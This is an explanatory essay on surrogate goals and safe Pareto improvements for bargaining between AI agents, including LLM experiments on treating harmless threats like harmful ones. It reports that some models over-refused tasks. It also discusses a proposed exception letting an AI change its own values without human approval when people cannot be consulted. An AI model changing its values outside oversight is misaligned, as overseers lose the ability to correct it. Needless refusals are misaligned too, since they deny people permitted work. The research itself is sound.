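In this example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Bob gives his agent the additional goal of stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money, which it should care about as much as stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn $100 instead. If the agent refuses her demand and she carries out this threat, she loses $100 and Bob is unharmed.

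Suppose the market is worth $500 to Alice and $600 to Bob, the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, carrying out either threat would cost Alice $100, and Bob's agent gives in to 70% of such threats. Either threat is worth 0.7 × $500 − 0.3 × $100 = $320 to Alice. Bob's expected loss is 0.7 × $600 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $720 if she threatens advertisements, but only $420 if she threatens to burn money. That $420 comes entirely from the cases where his agent gives in, and a surrogate goal does not reduce it.

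A surrogate goal gives Alice no reason to resist, unlike a policy of refusing all threats, which could save Bob more but would leave her worse off. With a surrogate goal, Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong her position is, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

The agent must give in to both kinds of threat equally often. If it gave in to only half of the threats to burn money, they would be worth $200 to Alice, and she would go back to threatening advertisements. If it gave in to threats to burn money more often than to threats of advertisements, it would attract more threats.

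If the two threats work equally well, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertisements, but this might backfire if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper. For example, the agent might respond to a threat to burn $95 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. It can follow this rule without caring about burnt money.

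Alice must also believe that the agent will follow the surrogate goal. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the goal is fake and the agent would ignore any threat to burn money. She will switch to threatening to burn money only if she has to burn no more than about $86. If she puts the chance that the goal is fake above about 8.6%, she won't switch even if the harmless threat costs her nothing to carry out.

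### A change that leaves everyone at least as well off

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, defined the idea for players who leave a game to representatives. If Π(G) is the outcome when the representatives play a game G, and *u* gives the original players' payoffs, then a modified game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

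*u*(Π(G′)) ≥ *u*(Π(G)) for every player, with certainty

In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so both representatives will raise armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

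The countries could instead tell their representatives to raise no armies but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war. Each cell of the table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| | With armies | Without armies, as the representatives value it | Without armies, as the countries value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
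| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that the new instructions are better without knowing how often their representatives would clash.

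This argument assumes that representatives never choose an action that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The instructions must also be visible, binding and conditional on the other country doing the same. If only Aliceland disarmed, Bobbesia could raise an army and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5.

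### Promises that others can check afterwards

It is hard to prove that a representative really dreads a harmless clash, especially if someone makes the decision in their head. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for improvements that rely only on promises about conduct, which others can check by watching what happens. Courts could enforce such promises, or the parties might keep them to protect their reputations.

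One example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can announce its claim or send its navy. If each expects to be the only one to send its navy, each expects a payoff of 5. No agreement can then satisfy both, because they can get at most 7 in total.

The two countries can still agree to play a "token game". Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. For each pair of choices, they have committed beforehand to a lottery over what they will actually do. These lotteries turn every payoff v into 0.6v + 2.

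| | Original payoffs | Average payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One chooses "navy", the other "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

If both countries write "navy", the lottery gives an equal chance of joint control and a real war, for an average of −4. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table has −5.5, which doesn't fit their formula.) The countries can't just cancel the war, because both would then write "navy", and a country that would otherwise have got 5 would get less. The token game has to keep the payoffs in proportion so that each country makes the same choice as before.

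This requirement also limits what token games can do. Suppose a two-player game could end in two different outcomes, neither of which can be improved for one player without making the other worse off. The payoffs in both outcomes must then stay the same. A formula *m*v + *b* that leaves two different values unchanged leaves every value unchanged, so the token game can't change any payoff. It therefore can't help in the division of 100 from the discussion of commitment races, where splits of 60–40 and 40–60 are both possible and neither wastes anything.

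An outsider could help, though. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players sell a security whose value depends on how a token game ends. In the division of 100, A and B could sell an outsider the right to collect 100 units if both demand 60 in the token game. If they clash in this way, they divide the real 100 units peacefully but hand over everything, so each still ends up with nothing. In the equilibrium where they clash 4% of the time, this right is worth 4 units, and sharing the proceeds raises each agent's expected payoff from 48 to 50. The outsider must have no influence over the agents' demands, and the agents must not be able to raise the price by committing to clash more often.

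Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments between the players produced safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But the payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because payments could move the gains from one player to the other.

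### Programs that renegotiate

Agents that can read each other's code have another option. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting between two people. The first person values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, and the second values slot 1 at 1 and slot 2 at 3. Both value slot 3 at 1, and both get nothing if the assistants don't agree. If each assistant is confident that the other will yield, each insists on its own person's favourite slot and the meeting doesn't happen.

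A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides used their original programs. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they act as the original programs would have. Here, both might propose slot 3. Two countries on the brink of war could similarly agree to a lottery that gives each the disputed territory with the same probability that it would have won the war.

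The programs might propose different improvements, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on the other's program, and then pick one from the overlap. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players at least the "Pareto meet minimum". This is a player's lowest payoff among the outcomes where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. For the meeting, it is 1 for each player.

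A player can safely offer this much because the other player gets no more from the fallback than from giving way completely, so the offer shouldn't encourage stubbornness. An offer of 2 each might encourage the other player to hold out.

The guarantee is sometimes weak. If two agents could divide 100 units in any way, including 100–0, the Pareto meet minimum is zero. Renegotiation would then ensure only that a clash was no worse for anyone than total surrender, though this would still be much better than a devastating war.

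The proof also assumes that players don't expect others to bargain harder against programs that renegotiate. And each program must be able to verify both what the others actually do and how they would have responded to different programs.

### Can language models treat both threats alike?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning their own money. GPT-4 helped write 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In one version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours. In another, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent on spreading them. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

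The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all of which were old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers wrote a long prompt to correct this and sampled each model 20 times per scenario. They then compared four methods:

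- **Prompting** explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model to respond to threats to burn money as it responds to ordinary threats.
- **The three-step method** asks the model whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a decision. Each step happens in a separate conversation.
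- **The three-step method with a trained translator** is the same, except that the model has had extra training for the rewriting step.

The three-step method's separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in to a threat if the conversation shows that the threat is harmless. In the last step, the model receives only an ordinary threat.

For each scenario, the researchers compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it originally gave in to the ordinary one, and averaged the squared differences. On this measure, an error of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and prompting did much worse. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and it learned more from its own answers than from GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 was poorly suited to the three-step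 method because it refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 scenarios gave usable results.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and didn't make models more likely to give in to pointless threats. Prompting changed responses to ordinary threats and had mixed effects on responses to pointless ones.

Another 1,216 scenarios gave models a chance to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. A model that had adopted the surrogate goal too broadly might waste effort on this, for example by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting changed it by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points.

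Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method had much effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding or truthfulness. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, do much worse on some capability tests, apparently because Claude refused more questions. Overall, the three-step method had the fewest side effects.

These results show that developers can get models to treat two clearly matched threats alike. But the models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign, and it isn't obvious what the matching response to burnt money would be. The experiments also didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch threats, which is what would protect Bob.

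### What could stop agents from using these methods

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, a commitment race might leave two AIs with successors each bound to demand 60% of the same resource. A clause withdrawing the demand after a clash might not help, because each AI would fear that the other would exploit the clause by demanding more.

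A sensible safety rule could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers forbid the AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could approve. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult people. The exception would carry some risk, since the AI would have to judge for itself whether a new goal qualified.

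Agents might also demand more because they expect a clash to be less harmful. In the division of 100, renegotiation could give each agent 40 after a clash instead of nothing. If they still committed to demanding 60 only 20% of the time, each would expect 49.6 instead of 48. But an agent that expects renegotiation no longer risks anything by committing. Committing gets it 60 instead of 50 if the other agent waits, and it gets 40 either way if the other commits. If both reason this way, they always commit and get 40 each, less than the 48 they would have expected without renegotiation.

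Other agents may therefore refuse to take part unless they are sure that taking part won't lead to higher demands. The agenda considers two standards. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands only what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other wouldn't take part. The agents that always commit could meet the first standard but not the second, and researchers don't yet know which standard is necessary.

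The order of decisions may matter too. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand still has something to lose from a threat, so it has less reason to be reckless. But if it makes its demands first, knowing it will adopt a surrogate goal later, it may ask for too much.

The group plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, misunderstand safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), or are too confident about unsettled questions. It will start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a guide to this work, discusses which mistakes are clear enough to count as failures. The group acknowledges in its agenda that such failures may be rare and that results from current models may not carry over to future ones. Correcting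 the failures could also backfire if it made models delay helpful commitments.

### Deflecting threats from agents one can't contact

Most of these methods need some kind of contact. To play a token game, both sides must reveal their choices together, see the same lottery and find out whether anyone breaks a promise. Renegotiation could work without contact in principle, but only if both sides could predict each other almost as well as if they had each other's code.

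A surrogate goal is less demanding because one side can adopt it alone. Suppose a distant simulator threatens to create suffering minds unless an agent serves its values. The agent could have a policy of treating wasting the same amount of computing as equally bad. If the simulator predicted this, it could threaten to waste the computing instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. The agent wouldn't have to work out which threat the simulator had made, because it would respond to both the same way.

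But the simulator would have to be confident in its prediction. Alice could ask to see how Bob's agent worked, yet with her payoffs, a doubt of more than 8.6% was enough to make her stay with the harmful threat. A distant threatener that knows only what agents of a certain type tend to do would probably have more doubt than that. It would also have to guess which kinds of waste the agent minded. The agent could make this easier by letting any pure waste of the same size count.

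A badly designed surrogate goal could also attract new threats. A distant agent that can't harm anything the target cares about can still threaten to waste its own resources, so the target should count this waste only if the threatener could have carried out an equally credible harmful threat. Bob's agent might be able to check whether Alice can afford advertisements, but an agent can only guess what a civilisation it has never observed could do. If it overestimates such a civilisation's ability to do harm, it lets harmless civilisations extort it. If the threatener doesn't notice the surrogate goal, the agent is no worse off, provided that it responds to harmful threats as it did before.

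Surrogate goals also don't help against a threatener that ignores how its targets decide, since it has no reason to switch to a harmless threat. They are most useful against one that adjusts to how its targets decide but sometimes misjudges them, because it may then carry out threats it expected to succeed.
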